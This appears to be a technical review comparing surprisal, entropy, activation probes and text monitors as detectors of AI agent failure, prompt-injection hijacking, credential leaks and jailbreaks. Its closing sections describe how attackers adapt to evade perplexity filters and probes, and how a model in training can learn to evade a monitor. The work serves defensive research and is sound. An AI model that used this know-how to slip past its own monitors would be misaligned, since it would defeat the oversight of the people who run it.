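Coding tasks give mixed support. On TerminalBench 2.0, where agents work in a command line, stated confidence had an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.78 halfway through. Agents switched paths less than on BrowseComp but more than on Humanity's Last Exam, where the early signals were weak. It may matter more that commands can change files permanently, so an early mistake in a coding task is harder to recover from than a fruitless web search.

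The wording of the confidence question may not fully explain the weak early signal. The original question was about whether the current step would find useful information. When the researchers asked one model whether its final answer would be right, the signal was still weak until the end.

Halfway through GLM-4.7's BrowseComp runs, the agent's behaviour predicted failure better than its stated confidence did. A second model, GLM-5.1, checked the runs for signs such as repeated failed searches and reached an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for stated confidence.

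### When successful runs look more uncertain

*From Sequence to Structure* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found a more extreme reversal than DeepSeek's on τ²-bench, the set of simulated customer-service tasks. With Qwen3.5-27B as the agent, sequence probability had an AUROC of 0.205 on airline tasks and 0.301 on retail tasks.

An AUROC this far below 0.5 means that the score is informative but has the wrong sign, as first-token confidence did for the Vicuna models, although Ma and colleagues describe these results as close to random guessing. Failed runs usually looked more confident than successful ones, so flagging the most confident runs would have given an AUROC of 0.795 on the airline tasks. One possible cause is that an agent that gives up often ends with a predictable stock message handing the customer to a human.

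This result is not enough reason for an operator to reverse the rule, though. In the paper's main experiments, the same model and measure scored 0.547 on τ²-bench as a whole, which is higher than a simple average of its three domains could be. Even a perfect score on the third domain would bring that average only to 0.50. Ma and colleagues do not explain the difference. They may have pooled the runs differently, or treated high probability as a sign of failure in one experiment and of success in the other. The first test was also noisy, since random scores got 0.441 on the airline tasks. Still, the DeepSeek results independently show that token statistics can point the wrong way, and *AlphaDiana* found that the direction can change with the harness.

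Ma and colleagues' own method, RUPA, links each step to earlier ones and scores it by combining its entropy with the scores of the steps linked to it. The links are stronger for repeated actions and for reactions to failed tool calls than for steps that merely follow one another. Across six open models and three benchmarks, RUPA had an average AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.64 for entropy.

The links provide information that entropy doesn't. Among MiniMax-M2.7's lowest-entropy runs on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, RUPA separated failures from successes with an AUROC of about 0.85, while measures based on token probabilities scored about 0.5.

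### Adding repetition and mismatch to surprisal

An agent stuck in a loop can become more confident with each repeat, since copied text is easy to predict. Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, therefore combine surprisal with three measures of behaviour:

- **Surprisal** ($U$) is the mean surprisal of the tokens that carry content. It leaves out numbers, common function words and tokens that the model found very predictable.
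- **Repetition** ($D^{\text{rep}}$) is high when the agent's message resembles one of its recent messages in both meaning and wording.
- **Tool mismatch** ($D^{\text{tool}}$) is high when a tool's output differs in meaning from the call that produced it.
- **User mismatch** ($D^{\text{user}}$) is high when the user's reply differs in meaning from the agent's message.

The risk of a step is the largest of these after weighting, with measures that don't apply to the step counted as zero:

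$$r_t = \max\bigl(U_t,\; \alpha D^{\text{rep}}_t,\; \beta D^{\text{tool}}_t,\; \gamma D^{\text{user}}_t\bigr).$$

To score the run, TRACER sorts the steps from highest risk $r_{(1)}$ to lowest and combines the mean of the worst $K$ with the very worst:

$$R = (1-w)\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} r_{(i)} + w\, r_{(1)}.$$

Suppose the travel agent sends almost the same hotel search for the fourth time, with a surprisal of 0.8 nats. The search's similarity to the previous one is 0.95 in meaning and 0.9 in wording, so its repetition score is the product, 0.855. With a weight of 2, this raises the step's risk to 1.71, so the loop shows up despite the low surprisal. A search for hotels in a different city might be just as similar in meaning but only 0.4 in wording. Its weighted repetition score would be 0.76, too low to raise the step's risk.

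Tayebati and colleagues tested TRACER on τ²-bench with three commercial models in three domains. They didn't test its surprisal measure alone, so we don't know how much TRACER improves on surprisal. The closest baseline is normalized entropy, which had an average AUROC of 0.57 over the nine model-domain combinations, against 0.73 for TRACER. The abstract's gain of "up to 37.1%" is the relative improvement for one combination, GPT-4.1-mini on airline tasks, where semantic entropy scored 0.541 and TRACER 0.742. Surprisal may contribute little to TRACER's performance, because tuning the weights on labelled runs tended to give more weight to the tool mismatch.

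Ma and colleagues retested TRACER on six open models and found much smaller gains. The table shows average AUROCs from both papers.

| Test | Entropy | Sequence probability | TRACER | RUPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, Tayebati and colleagues | 0.57 | – | 0.73 | – |
| τ²-bench, Ma and colleagues | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Terminal-Bench 2, Ma and colleagues | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
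| GAIA, Ma and colleagues | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.74 |

On τ²-bench, TRACER's lead over entropy shrinks from 0.16 in one paper to less than 0.02 in the other. The two papers used different models, and researchers may tune a competing method's weights less carefully than its inventors did. Even so, an operator should expect the gain to depend heavily on the set-up.

The early-warning results are also weaker than they look. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on retail tasks, TRACER crossed its alarm threshold within the first 20% of the run in 97.3% of failed runs, but Tayebati and colleagues do not report how many successful runs crossed it. TRACER's AUROC in this setting was 0.673. A score that flags a share $\text{TPR}$ of failures at a false positive rate of $\text{FPR}$ has an AUROC of at least $\text{TPR} \times (1-\text{FPR})$. So if the early warnings ranked runs no better than the full score did,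 they also flagged at least $1 - 0.673/0.973$, or 31%, of successful runs.

### Run length as a simpler explanation

Failed runs are often longer than successful ones, so a detector that mostly tracks length can look better than it is. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) tested how well length alone separates failures from successes on 660 runs from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. Step count had an AUROC of 0.72 and transcript length 0.64. A detector that looked for repeated cycles scored 0.67, lower than step count, because an agent that gives up early may not repeat anything.

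The step count did about as well on τ-bench as TRACER did on τ²-bench in its own paper. The models and tasks differ, so this does not show that TRACER measures run length. But longer runs have more chances to score high because TRACER uses the worst steps, and neither Tayebati and colleagues nor Ma and colleagues compared their methods with a step count.

Transcript length is no more stable a signal than entropy. On airline tasks, failing agents worked longer before they gave up, and length had an AUROC of 0.74. On retail tasks, failed runs were slightly shorter than successful ones, and the AUROC was 0.46. These estimates are rough because only 64 of the 660 runs succeeded.

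Stated confidence has the same problem. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5-32B answered 300 questions in at most six steps each and stated at every step how likely it was to reach the right answer. With all steps pooled, these estimates had an AUROC of 0.59, compared with 0.56 for the number of steps taken so far. But predictions based on the step count had a smaller squared error. Stated confidence did not consistently beat the step count in the paper's other experiments either.

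Lin and colleagues tested only stated confidence here, not token probabilities. Their results don't contradict the 0.85 that Li and colleagues found, because that figure applies to the last step of much longer runs, and they support the finding that confidence reveals little before that step.

Total run length is a misleading baseline for early warnings. It scored 0.65 because runs that hit the six-step limit rarely succeeded, but a live monitor doesn't have the total length until the run ends. Any early detector should instead have to beat a baseline that uses the number of steps taken so far.

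### Unusual behaviour that is not failure

An agent can also complete the user's task and still do something it shouldn't, such as reading private files the task didn't require. No published work appears to test whether surprisal or entropy can detect misbehaviour that an agent chooses without an attacker, such as sabotage or deliberately exceeding its permissions. The hijacked banking agents are the closest case, but an attacker's text caused their behaviour.

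The results on failing runs don't fill this gap. An agent that exceeds its permissions may do so confidently, with an ordinary command it has used many times before, so the command and its wording need not be improbable.

Other detectors look at which actions the agent took, and in what order, instead of token probabilities. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan et al., 2025) learns the normal order of tool calls from harmless runs. It splits each run into short chains of calls, and a language model summarizes the conditions under which each chain normally occurs. For example, a clinic agent normally refers patients with knee pain to orthopaedics. TraceAegis flags a new run if it contains an unfamiliar chain, or a familiar one in the wrong circumstances, such as when the agent sends a patient with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat specialist.

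This worked well for a clinic agent and a purchasing agent, which both follow a fixed workflow. TraceAegis also caught 132 of 140 runs with a disrupted sequence of steps when a company simulated attacks on a tool that searches for software vulnerabilities. A research agent that may search and read in any order has far fewer regularities for TraceAegis to learn.

*DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) presents a small network specifically for detecting hijacked runs. The network reads the text of each step and checks whether the agent's action involves an address outside the user's known contacts. It labels each step as harmless, the entry point of an injection, a hijacked action, or an injection that the agent resisted. DriftNet caught 99% of the runs in which the agent obeyed an injection for a step or two and then returned to its task. A simpler classifier that used surface features,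 such as the number of steps, outside recipients and suspicious keywords, caught only 11% of them.

The table compares the three detectors. The false positive rates for TraceAegis follow from its precision and recall on test sets with equal numbers of normal and abnormal runs.

| Detector | Target | Caught | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraceAegis, clinic | Wrong order or circumstances | 96% | 3% |
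| TraceAegis, purchasing | Wrong order or circumstances | 93% | 7% |
| DriftNet | Hijacked runs | 98% | 1.5% |
| Surface features | Hijacked runs | 58% | 11% |

DriftNet's results probably overstate how well it would do in practice. One language model generated all the runs, and 86% of them can be classified correctly just by looking up which fictional user and organization they involve.

In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) target mistakes and wasted effort, such as wrong tool arguments, loops and continuing after the task is done. They planted such errors in more than 30,000 successful runs and trained a language model with 4 billion parameters to find them. Its F1 scores for normal and faulty runs averaged 0.82, compared with 0.70 without this training. It correctly identified both the faulty step and the error in 54% of cases, up from 6%. A language model wrote everything that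 followed each planted error, so the detector may have partly learned to recognize that model's style. None of the planted errors represented an agent trying to do harm.

Poisoned memory is harder to see in a log of tool calls. Many agents keep notes between sessions, and an attacker who plants a false note can influence a run weeks later. If the agent fetches its notes with a tool, the log shows a retrieval followed by, for example, an email to an unfamiliar address. But a harmless run looks the same if the user asked the agent to email someone details from its notes. If the harness adds the notes to the prompt automatically, the log shows no retrieval at all.

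Token scores have one advantage here, because the model assigns a surprisal to every note it reads, however the note reaches the prompt. That would help detect a note full of jumbled text, but a plausible sentence such as "the accounts team has moved to a new address" would probably pass, as fluent injections do elsewhere.

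## Activation probes compared on cost and false positives

Surprisal and entropy reduce a model's internal state at each position to one or two numbers, using the same formula for every task. An activation probe reads the internal state directly, using weights learned for one task, such as recognizing injected instructions. It can therefore detect information that hardly affects the next token's probability, but someone has to train it first.

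### How a linear probe scores a token

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. After each layer, it represents the token as a list of several thousand numbers, the activation vector $h$. A linear probe takes this vector from one layer, often near the middle, and computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The vector $w$ holds one learned weight for each number in $h$, and $b$ is a learned constant. The function $\sigma$ turns the sum $w \cdot h + b$, called the logit, into a probability. For a made-up vector $h = (1.5, 0.5, 1)$, with $w = (2, -1, 0.5)$ and $b = -1$, the logit is 3 − 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 2 and the probability is 0.88.

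Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ on labelled examples to minimize $-\log p$ for the bad cases and $-\log(1-p)$ for the harmless ones. The model itself does not change. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) uses this method to detect whether an agent has read an injection, with a separate probe for every layer of every model. Each probe reads one position, just before the agent's first output token.

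### From token scores to one score

A probe that scores every token needs a pooling rule to combine the scores, as surprisal does. Suppose five tokens have logits of −3, −2, 4, 3 and −2, and harmless tokens with a logit of −2 follow them. The table shows the final probability under six rules.

| Pooling rule | Five tokens alone | 100 harmless tokens added | 900,000 harmless tokens added |
|---|---|---|---|
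| Mean | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Last token | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Mean weighted towards high scores | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.12 |
| Highest token | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Highest two-token average | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Highest moving average | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The weighted mean gives each token a weight of $e^{\text{logit}}$. With this weighting, a short attack still stands out among 100 harmless tokens but not among 900,000, because the small weights add up. The moving average gives half its weight to the newest token and half to the previous average. The last three rules keep the attack visible, but in a real text they also give harmless tokens more chances to produce a high score by accident.

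Attention probes also use a weighted mean, but they learn the weights separately from the scores. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's probes use a rolling or moving average, while OpenAI's use attention with a decay.

### Labels, access and retraining

A surprisal baseline needs only harmless runs, whereas a probe needs labelled examples of both harmless and harmful runs. The number of examples used varies widely. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained on about 3,200 prompts. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, used a dataset with 86,800 labelled training examples. Alfano and colleagues used more than a million labelled passages from 52,387 conversations, and their probe was still improving at that size. A language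 model labelled the passages, with several calls for each, so the labelling alone took a lot of computing.

A probe also needs the model's activations, which providers of commercial models do not normally return. As with surprisal, an operator can instead run an open model over the transcript and probe that model's activations. Alfano and colleagues tested a similar setup with Beam, a model made by their company, Reflection AI. Their probe read Beam's activations while Beam processed transcripts written by DeepSeek V4.1, and it detected harm about as well as it did in Beam's own transcripts. However, this adds a full model run, and the activations come from the model reading the transcript, not from the agent.

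A probe works only with the model it was trained on, because the same position in the activation vector can mean something different in another model, and the vectors may differ in length. After a model change, an operator has to collect new activations for the old labelled examples and retrain the probe, whereas surprisal requires only new harmless runs.

*What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) separates jailbreaks from harmless prompts by tracking the trend in entropy at an intermediate layer, which requires access to the model's internals but no trained classifier. On Llama-3.1-8B, its best measure had a mean AUROC of 0.941. But harmful prompts were associated with a downward trend in Llama and Qwen3 and an upward one in Gemma, so an operator still needs some labelled attacks to learn which direction to flag.

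### Arithmetic per token

For text the agent reads, a linear probe usually takes less computation than surprisal. To compute surprisal, the model uses its internal state to calculate a score for every token in the vocabulary, and each score takes as much arithmetic as a linear probe. With a vocabulary of 50,000, surprisal therefore takes about 50,000 times as much arithmetic as the probe for each token read. For text the agent writes, the model has already computed these scores to choose the next token.

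The table uses this vocabulary and an activation vector of 5,120 numbers, as in Beam. The figures for Beam and Kimi K3, one of the text monitors that Alfano and colleagues tested, assume that each token takes two operations for every parameter the model uses to process it.

| Computation | Operations per token |
|---|---|
| Beam itself, 23 billion active parameters | 46 billion |
| Linear probe | 10,000 |
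| Alfano and colleagues' probe | 690,000 |
| Surprisal and entropy, written tokens | about 200,000 |
| Surprisal and entropy, read tokens | about 500 million |
| Kimi K3 as a text monitor, 104 billion active parameters | 208 billion |

Even for read tokens, surprisal adds only about 1% to the compute needed to run Beam. A text monitor needs far more, and if it checks every step, it also has to process earlier parts of the transcript repeatedly, although caching avoids much of that work. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes use less than one ten-thousandth of the compute of a language model, while McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, estimate about one millionth for theirs. Both estimates leave out the compute for the activations because the agent has to produce them anyway.

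### Storage for a run of 50,000 tokens

At two bytes per number, 20 log-probabilities per token take

$$50{,}000 \times 20 \times 2 = 2{,}000{,}000 \text{ bytes},$$

or 2 megabytes, not counting the names of the 20 tokens. An activation vector of 5,120 numbers per token takes 512 megabytes, 256 times as much. For 10,000 such runs, the totals are 20 gigabytes and 5.1 terabytes.

A probe that runs live needs to store only its scores, which take up 0.1 megabytes for the whole run. It doesn't need to keep earlier activations in memory. An attention probe can keep running totals of the weighted scores and the weights, and divide the first total by the second after each token.

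Storing activations lets an operator train a new probe on old runs. Kramár and colleagues recommend keeping them on disk when a probe reads a single layer, because this makes it faster to try new designs. An operator can instead save the text and run the model over it again to recompute the activations. Storing fewer token positions also saves space. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of injection in agents that operate a computer, records 107,520 numbers per step, taken from six layers and five ways of pooling. At two bytes each, that is about 0.22 megabytes per step, or about 22 megabytes for a run of 100 steps.

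### Latency and engineering

A probe that needs little arithmetic can still slow a model down, because the serving software has to copy activations out of the model, run the probe and perhaps hold back tokens until their scores arrive. Alfano and colleagues measured this overhead with Beam on four graphics processors and up to 64 simultaneous users. When the probe shared one of the four processors, throughput fell by up to 8%. At 64 users, it fell by 4.8%, and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

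Moving the probe to a fifth processor cut the throughput loss to 0.6%. But this takes 25% more hardware, so throughput per processor falls by about 20%. A less busy system or a different design might waste less of the extra processor.

Moving data and waiting cause most of these delays. The probe's arithmetic adds little, since it is about 0.0015% of Beam's. A surprisal alarm would cause some of the same delay if the harness held each token until the alarm had checked it. A text monitor takes about a second per item, according to *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026).

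### Probes for Gemini and the problem of long prompts

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They compared pooling rules on prompts that differed from the training data, including some that were mostly code and averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They also used Gemini 2.5 Flash as a text monitor to classify the same prompts. The window probe in the table takes attention-weighted averages over windows of 10 tokens and keeps the highest.

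| | Linear probe, mean | Attention probe | Window probe | Text monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11% | 10% | 6.7% | 14% |
| Long harmless prompts flagged | 0.5% | 0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 14% | 10% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks missed | 99% | 88% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 63% | 36% | 26% | 14% |
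| Known jailbreaks missed | 70% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 8.7% |

The simple linear probe missed nearly every attack in long prompts because it averages over all tokens. Using the highest token score instead can cause false positives. One probe that summed the highest scores from 20 learned readouts caught every attack in long prompts but also flagged 82% of long harmless prompts. Training an attention probe on long prompts cut its miss rate on them to 1.3%, but took 22 times as much compute. The window probe did almost as well when trained only on short prompts.

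If 10 of 10,000 short prompts were attacks, the window probe would catch about nine and flag about 70 harmless prompts, which is workable for a first check. The false positive rate is about ten times as high on harmless security questions, so a service for security professionals would get far more false positives.

Kramár and colleagues' main results don't support their claim that one of their probes outperforms all the language models they tested. On their weighted error rate, which penalizes false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 2.04% and that probe scored 2.50%. With a fifth of the weight on missed attacks, the window probe scored 0.88% and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1.32%. The ranking depends on how much weight an operator gives to missed attacks, and many of the differences are within the margin of error. Near equality is still a strong result for the probes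 because they cost less to run.

The study covers only prompts, so it doesn't show whether a probe can detect partway through a run that an agent has started to do harm.

### Finding harm inside a long agent run

Alfano and colleagues tested an activation probe on agent transcripts. They divided the transcripts into passages, each containing one request, action or explanation, and labelled each passage as harmful or harmless. The probe carries forward a summary of earlier tokens, so each score also depends on what came before. The test set contained 6,282 runs with a median length of about 19,000 tokens. They set each detector's threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless runs in a separate validation set.

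| Detector | Harmful passages caught | Harmful runs caught | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe with memory | 93% | 94% | 5.4% |
| Probe without memory | 83% | 93% | 5.3% |
| Kimi K3, text monitor | 73% | 93% | 5.9% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, text monitor | 61% | 91% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, text monitor | 52% | 86% | 4.8% |

The probe has a large lead in finding the harmful passage, but Kimi K3 does almost as well at identifying which runs contain harm at this threshold. The comparison also favors the probe because it was trained on labels produced by the same procedure as the test labels. The text monitors had no such training and made only one call per passage.

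At a stricter threshold meant to flag 1% of harmless runs, the probe flagged 0.98% of them and caught 80% of harmful runs, but only 65% of harmful passages.

The probe flagged 5.4% of harmless runs but 10.8% of harmless passages. The passage rate can be higher because most of the false alarms occurred inside harmful runs, where the probe flagged 21% of harmless passages, compared with 0.8% in wholly harmless runs. When the researchers read some of these flagged passages, many appeared to be harmful after all, so labeling mistakes explain part of the gap.

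The false positive rate also depended on where the runs came from. With the threshold at the 5% setting, the probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions from a separate dataset, 2.5% of harmless synthetic runs, 6.9% of harmless runs from deployment and about 19% of harmless runs from the security company Gray Swan. The Gray Swan figure is very uncertain, with a standard error of almost nine percentage points, but the other three still differ widely.

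Training data from the wrong source also hurt detection. The metric was a version of AUROC limited to false positive rates below 10%, on which guessing scores 0.5. On deployment and vendor data, a probe trained only on synthetic runs scored 0.70, compared with 0.84 for one trained on a mixture of sources. On synthetic runs, the two probes scored almost the same, so an operator who tested the first probe only on synthetic data would not have noticed the problem.

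### A high AUROC can hide many missed cases

McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognize high-stakes conversations, such as those about medical or financial advice, where the model's answer could cause serious harm. GPT-4o wrote the training examples. They tested the probes on six datasets from other sources, mostly human-written text such as medical dialogues.

The best probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91, about the same as text monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters. At a false positive rate of 1%, however, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, and the best text monitor caught 55%. Detection would probably be harder in ordinary use, because the tests excluded ambiguous examples.

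*Beyond AUROC* (2026) makes the same point about jailbreak detectors that read a model's internals. It recommends reporting the detection rate for each kind of attack at a strict false positive rate, along with the false alarm rate on realistic harmless traffic. Few of the surprisal results in earlier sections meet that standard either.

Individual words caused false positives in the high-stakes probe. It flagged a question about leaving through emergency exit doors to collect a food delivery, but not the same question without the word "emergency". Rare names cause similar false positives with surprisal, but the probe probably made this error because "emergency" often appeared in the kind of text it was trained to flag.

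McKenzie and colleagues improved the probes by adding as few as 32 labelled examples from deployment. With more such examples, the probes outperformed the best prompted text monitor. A small deployment sample can therefore be worth collecting even when synthetic data are plentiful.

The best pooling rules also differed from those for Gemini. Rules that used every token, including a plain mean, worked better than taking the highest single score. Whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on its whole context, while a request for an attack may occupy one sentence of a million-token prompt. An operator therefore needs to consider how much of the text will contain the signal when choosing a pooling rule.

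### Detecting hijacked agents

*Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think*, the study that found higher entropy in hijacked banking agents, also trained probes on the same nine models to distinguish hijacked runs from runs in which the agent kept to the user's task. At a threshold that allowed 5% false positives, the share of hijacked runs the probes caught ranged from 85.7% for Gemma-3-12B to 100% for three other models.

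These results come from the point where the agent had just read the tool's output. For three models, the study also trained probes at the point where the agent called its next tool:

| Model | Caught after the tool output | Caught at the function call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 87% |
| Qwen3-14B | 97% | 53% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 99% | 67% |

The earlier position gives the harness time to stop the action, which the entropy gap did not, but it makes the result harder to interpret. If the probe detected a decision to obey the attacker, it would probably have worked at least as well while the agent was carrying out that decision. It may instead have detected that the agent had just read an injection. The two usually occurred together in this study because the agents obeyed most of the injections. If so, the probe could raise many false alarms on an agent that usually resists injections.

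The tests were also fairly easy. The researchers trained the probes on 80% of the runs and tested them on the other 20%. If they assigned runs at random, nearly every task and wording in the test data also appeared in the training data.

*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* shows that such probes can score well by picking up on features of the conversation rather than the injection itself. In standard datasets, injected and harmless examples tend to come at different points in a conversation and after different amounts of text. Across six text agents, these conversation statistics alone had AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.98, almost the same as the 0.93 to 0.98 that other researchers had reported for injection probes. Probes trained in the standard way also flagged most harmless examples that matched the attacks, such as the same conversation without the injection.

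This is a serious problem for an agent that reads many ordinary instructions in emails and manuals. The remedy is to include matched harmless examples in training and testing, but these take more work to collect. According to the same paper, Anthropic already runs injection probes on tool outputs in many of its products, so the method is practical. However, high scores in standard tests are a poor guide to how many false alarms to expect.

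### Detecting stolen credentials before the agent writes them

Many agents have passwords or access keys in their context while they read text from strangers. Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, built a detector that checks whether a model is about to reveal these credentials. In each layer in the last quarter of the model, it measures how far the activations are from their usual values on harmless prompts. A small neural network then turns these distances into a score, so the detector is not a linear probe.

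On single-turn prompts with Qwen-7B, the detector had an AUROC of 0.998 and a false positive rate of 1.5%. LLaMA Guard, reading the model's output, had an AUROC of 0.85 and a false positive rate of 18%. In a broader test on public injection benchmarks, the detector caught 88% of attacks with the same 1.5% false positive rate and added about one millisecond of latency. It runs before the model writes anything, so it still worked when an attacker asked for the password in encoded form.

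Chauhan and Revankar call the results preliminary. They knew where the credentials were in each prompt and used that knowledge to choose where to read the activations. The detector also doesn't cover credentials that an agent puts in tool-call arguments, which is a major gap because agents normally use credentials there.

### Which comparisons are direct

The clearest direct comparison of surprisal with probes comes from studies of hallucination. Obeso and colleagues, and Vijayvargiya and Lokesh, each tested both methods on the same text from the same models, and the probes usually did better.

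*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) compares linear probes with attention entropy, not token-level entropy. Attention entropy measures how widely the model spreads its attention over earlier tokens, rather than how uncertain it is about the next one. On one set of questions, the probes had AUROCs of at least 0.997, compared with 0.866 to 0.941 for attention entropy. On TruthfulQA, a harder set, the probes scored 0.904 to 0.925.

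The banking study comes closest for prompt injection, but it did not test entropy as a detector. The injection and credential results can't be compared because the models, attacks and harmless examples all differ.

For jailbreaks, the false positive rates of the entropy detector and the probe in this report are not directly comparable, because the tests used different models and prompts. The entropy detector built by Alshaalan and Rodrigues, tested on open models, flagged about 22% of harmless prompts chosen to be as hard to predict as the attacks. The Gemini window probe, tested on Gemini, flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding requests. The jailbreak audit by Pratap and colleagues did not include a probe.

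The Gemini, cyber-misuse and high-stakes studies compared probes with text monitors on the same data, but none included surprisal. A fair test of probes, text monitors and surprisal would run all three on the same agent transcripts, with thresholds set so that each method flags the same share of whole harmless runs.

### Surprisal, probes and text monitors side by side

The false positive rates in the table come from different tests, so they show the range an operator might face and not a ranking.

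| | Surprisal and entropy | Activation probes | Text monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Token probabilities, or an open model that scores the text | Activations, or an open model that reads the text | The text alone |
| Training data | Harmless runs for a baseline; some attacks if the direction of the signal is unknown | Labelled harmful and harmless examples, from about 3,200 to over a million; retraining for each model | None if a prompt describes the task; labelled examples for a specialized monitor |
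| Running cost | Almost none for written tokens; about 1% of the agent's arithmetic for read tokens | Very little arithmetic; up to 8% lower throughput in Alfano and colleagues' test | Another model run for each check |
| False positives | About 22% for fluent suffixes (Alshaalan and Rodrigues); 4–13% for dictated strings (Pang and colleagues) | 0.7% of ordinary prompts (Kramár and colleagues); 0.6–19% of agent runs, depending on their source (Alfano and colleagues); most matched harmless examples in injection tests | 0.3% of ordinary prompts and 14% of security questions (Kramár and colleagues); about 5–6% of agent runs (Alfano and colleagues) |
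| What it can detect | Jumbled text, recited strings and some guessed facts | Behaviour covered by its training labels, including harmful requests in fluent language | Behaviour that a prompt can describe and the transcript reveals |
| Main gaps | Fluent attacks and confident errors | New domains, harmless look-alikes and, with the wrong pooling rule, long contexts | Subtle harm spread over a long run, and actions whose purpose the text does not reveal |

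## How well each signal holds up against deliberate evasion

Most of the error rates reported so far come from attacks that weren't designed to evade the detector. A determined attacker may learn how a detector works, or keep trying until something gets through. Detectors can perform far worse against such adapted attacks than on a standard benchmark.

### What each party can see and change

An outsider who plants text in a web page or an email controls only that text, normally can't see the rest of the transcript or the scores, and may never learn whether an alarm went off. A user attempting a jailbreak writes whole messages, sees each reply and can try again, so the user learns a little about the detector from every blocked request.

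A model can learn to evade a monitor during training, even without an attacker. If its reward depends partly on the monitor's score, training reinforces any behaviour that scores well, including bad behaviour the monitor misses.

| | What it takes to affect surprisal | What it takes to affect a probe |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider who writes text the agent reads | Ordinary fluent writing, with no access to the model | Access to the model and the probe, or repeated feedback; some attacks also escape by luck |
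| User attempting a jailbreak | Ordinary fluent writing, with replies as feedback | Feedback on the probe's verdicts, with no access to activations |
| Model in training | A reward that depends on surprisal or entropy; ordinary training can also change what they mean | A reward that depends on the probe; ordinary training can also make its threshold wrong |

### Perplexity thresholds after attackers adapt

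Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, chose a simple safety rule, that the model must never write the word "purple". It is always clear whether an output breaks this rule, so any failure comes from the defence. They trained three open models to obey the rule and put a perplexity filter in front of them.

This combination stopped every attack that used an ordinary adversarial suffix. After the researchers adapted the attacks to the filter, it stopped none on an instruction-tuned Llama, 6.7% on Vicuna and 24.2% on Llama-2-chat. Almost all the adapted prompts had lower perplexity than any prompt without a suffix, so no upper limit on perplexity could have separated the two groups. A lower limit might have caught these prompts, but an attacker who knew about it could adapt again.

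The researchers had full access to the models, which attackers on a commercial system lack, but getting past the filter itself required little more than knowing what it measured. The test covered only whole-prompt filters, so it doesn't show how a sliding window or CUSUM would have performed.

Checking the output for the forbidden word did hold up against evasion. Kim and colleagues argue that an input filter never measures exactly what the rule forbids. An agent's harness can reduce this mismatch by checking actions directly, for example whether a payment goes to an account the user named.

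Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* also compared adapted and unadapted attacks, across eight defences and three attack methods. In 16 of the 24 combinations, the adapted attack did at least as well as the unadapted one. In the other eight it did worse, perhaps because the defence gave the attacker misleading feedback without making the model safer. An operator should therefore test a detector with both kinds of attack.

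A defence tested only on old attacks can look stronger than it is. On one test set, attacks made for Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time against that model but only 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5, which Google had trained to resist injections. New attacks aimed at Gemini 2.5 then succeeded 94.6% of the time in one scenario. That defence was training rather than a monitor, but an operator who tests a surprisal threshold only on old attacks could overestimate it in the same way.

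### Fluency costs an attacker little

A detector is hard to evade if evading it means giving up something the attack needs. Surprisal is weak by this standard, because an attacker may want fluent text anyway. Fluent text gives the agent a clear instruction and looks normal to a person who reads it. Fluent attacks therefore get past perplexity filters even when nobody has adapted them to do so.

A surprisal threshold therefore helps most against careless attackers who use jumbled text and least against those who write a plausible email.

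An outside attacker has less control over entropy in the text the agent writes, because that entropy also depends on the model, the harness and the user's request. But this does not make the signal reliable, since hijacking can raise or lower entropy even when the attacker isn't trying to evade detection.

### Why hiding a probe's score does not protect it

To evade a probe, an attacker has to change the model's activations in the right direction, which is harder to judge than whether a sentence reads well. An operator might hope that keeping the probe secret is enough to prevent evasion.

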